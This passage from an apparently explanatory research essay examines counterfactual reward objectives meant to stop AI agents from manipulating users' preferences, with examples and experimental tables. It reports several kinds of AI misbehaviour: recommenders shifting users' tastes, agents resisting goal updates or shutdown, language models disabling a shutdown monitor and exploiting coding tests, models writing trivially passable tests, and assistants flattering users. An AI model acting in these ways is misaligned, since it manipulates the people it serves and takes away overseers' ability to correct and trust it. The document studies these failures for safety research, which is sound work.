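A comment on the same post describes a case where the method does help. A website suggests five posts in turn, and a visitor leaves at the first one they don't click on. Visitors have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but anyone who clicks on it develops a taste for pandas and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average, compared with about 1 for five cat posts. The method scores posts by visitors' original opinions, under which the panda posts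 would earn only 0.66 clicks, so the system shows cats. However, if every available post changed people's opinions, the system would change them whatever it chose.

### The incentive to find out

An agent that doesn't know its counterfactual reward function can do better by learning about it. The agent may therefore want to influence its actual reward function so that it gives more information about what the function would have been under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no other reason to influence its actual reward function, provided that the reward function doesn't affect the state, carries no information about how the state will change, and scores only the state.

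Often the designer wants this. For example, an assistant might ask users how they like to receive criticism. But Everitt and colleagues also mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. They therefore describe the guarantee as somewhat weaker than the one for agents that plan as if today's reward function would guide all their later actions. Those agents have no incentive to influence the function.

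A cruder imputed value can also remove this incentive. If the operator announces that every reply will be scored as though the user were neutral, the assistant gains nothing by finding out what a particular user's attitude would have been. But an accurate value for each user requires information about that user, which the assistant may be able to extract.

### When a wrong value changes the choice

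In the opening example, misestimating the share of well-disposed users did not affect the ranking, because each kind of user either preferred sound assessments or was indifferent. The error can change the ranking if the two kinds of user prefer different things. For example, if the assistant can write a brief or a detailed assessment, neutral users might prefer the detailed one because they want to check the reasoning, while well-disposed users prefer the brief one because they trust the assistant and find the detail tiresome.

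| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among well-disposed users | 95% | 85% |
| Approval among neutral users | 60% | 75% |
| Score if 20% are well disposed (correct) | 67% | 77% |
| Score if 80% are well disposed (wrong) | 88% | 83% |

An operator might get the 80% figure by surveying current users after an earlier version of the assistant had praised them all. The new assistant can't change this figure, so it has no incentive to win anyone over. But it will learn to write brief assessments, which untouched users would approve of 10 points less often.

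The two styles score equally when the share is 60%, so the operator can choose between them with evidence that the share is below 60%, without knowing its exact value. A range from the previous section could provide that evidence even if it were too wide to measure influence.

### Errors that training can exploit

Training favors actions with high estimated rewards, and some of these estimates will be high by mistake. Suppose ten styles of reply all have a true counterfactual reward of 70%, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average nearly 75%. More data would shrink these random errors, but not a systematic one, such as a user model's overestimate of how much neutral users like confident language. An agent trained on that model would learn to sound confident even if it had no control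 incentive over anybody's attitude.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured errors of this kind with simulated users whose tastes respond to what a recommender shows them. They trained a model of the users on 7,500 sequences of ten interactions and used it to estimate how users would have valued the same items if their tastes had developed under random recommendations.

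The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement. They trained another, which they call penalised, to maximise the sum of three scores: actual engagement, engagement as judged by users' initial preferences, and engagement as judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. They trained each recommender twice, once on the simulated users and once on the learned model of them. In the table, the gain from influence is actual engagement minus the third score.

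| Recommender | Gain from influence: true | Estimated | Sum of the three scores: true | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, trained on the users | 8.58 | 3.53 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on the users | 0.71 | 1.54 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Engagement only, trained on the model | 8.23 | 5.01 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the model | 1.05 | 1.37 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly rank the penalised recommenders above the others. But they miss more than half of the first recommender's influence, and the errors in the sum make the two recommenders that manipulated users most look better than they were. An operator could have used the model to choose between recommenders, but not to report how much each one had changed its users.

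There is little sign that training exploited the model's errors. The penalised recommender trained on the model did almost as well with the users as the one trained directly on the users, and its estimated score was slightly below its actual score. But it could choose from only six kinds of recommendation list, which gave it few chances to find mistakes in the model. Its objective also still included actual engagement, so the penalty reduced the control incentive without removing it.

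### Tests on trained agents

Researchers have published only a few small tests of counterfactual objectives on trained agents. Farquhar and colleagues used small networks in a simulator, and Sahbane and colleagues used single-step games against an opponent with a fixed strategy.

The second of those games also shows that removing an incentive can prevent an agent from learning its task. One player sees a number and sends a signal about it, and the other bets on the number. The first player is usually rewarded when the bet is correct, but occasionally earns more if the bet is wrong in a particular way. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because influencing the other player was its only way to earn reward. *Shielding*, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps the old one if it fails, found the best honest strategy. An assistant that teaches people would have the same difficulty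 if the designer treated everything they learn as delicate.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses agents that resist changes to their goals. It lets an agent accept or reject updates as part of each action. The agent's reward is the return it predicts for the action if it *rejected* updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The prediction is the same whether the agent accepts or rejects, so the agent prefers to accept even if the prediction is wrong. Accuracy still matters for its other behaviour, because an agent that overestimated the value of disabling the update signal might take extra steps to disable it.

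In one of Hudson's two gridworlds, the agent had to cross tiles that could shut it down. Some did this through an authorised channel and others did not. An agent trained on the new reward usually disabled only the unauthorised shutdowns, as intended. Agents trained in four other ways, including one that always had to accept authorised updates, almost never did so.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, but only by describing the goal in a prompt. The models had to write code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed that they intended to do this. When their goal was simply to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still exploited the tests in 92% of cases. The result shows that these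 models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but it doesn't show that training would instil the goal.

The strongest experiments on trained language models don't use counterfactuals. *MONA* rewards each action without counting later rewards, so its agents have no control incentive over later states. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on held-out, high-quality tests. MONA agents can still gain by manipulating whoever approves the current action, so the method would not stop an assistant from flattering a user within a single reply.
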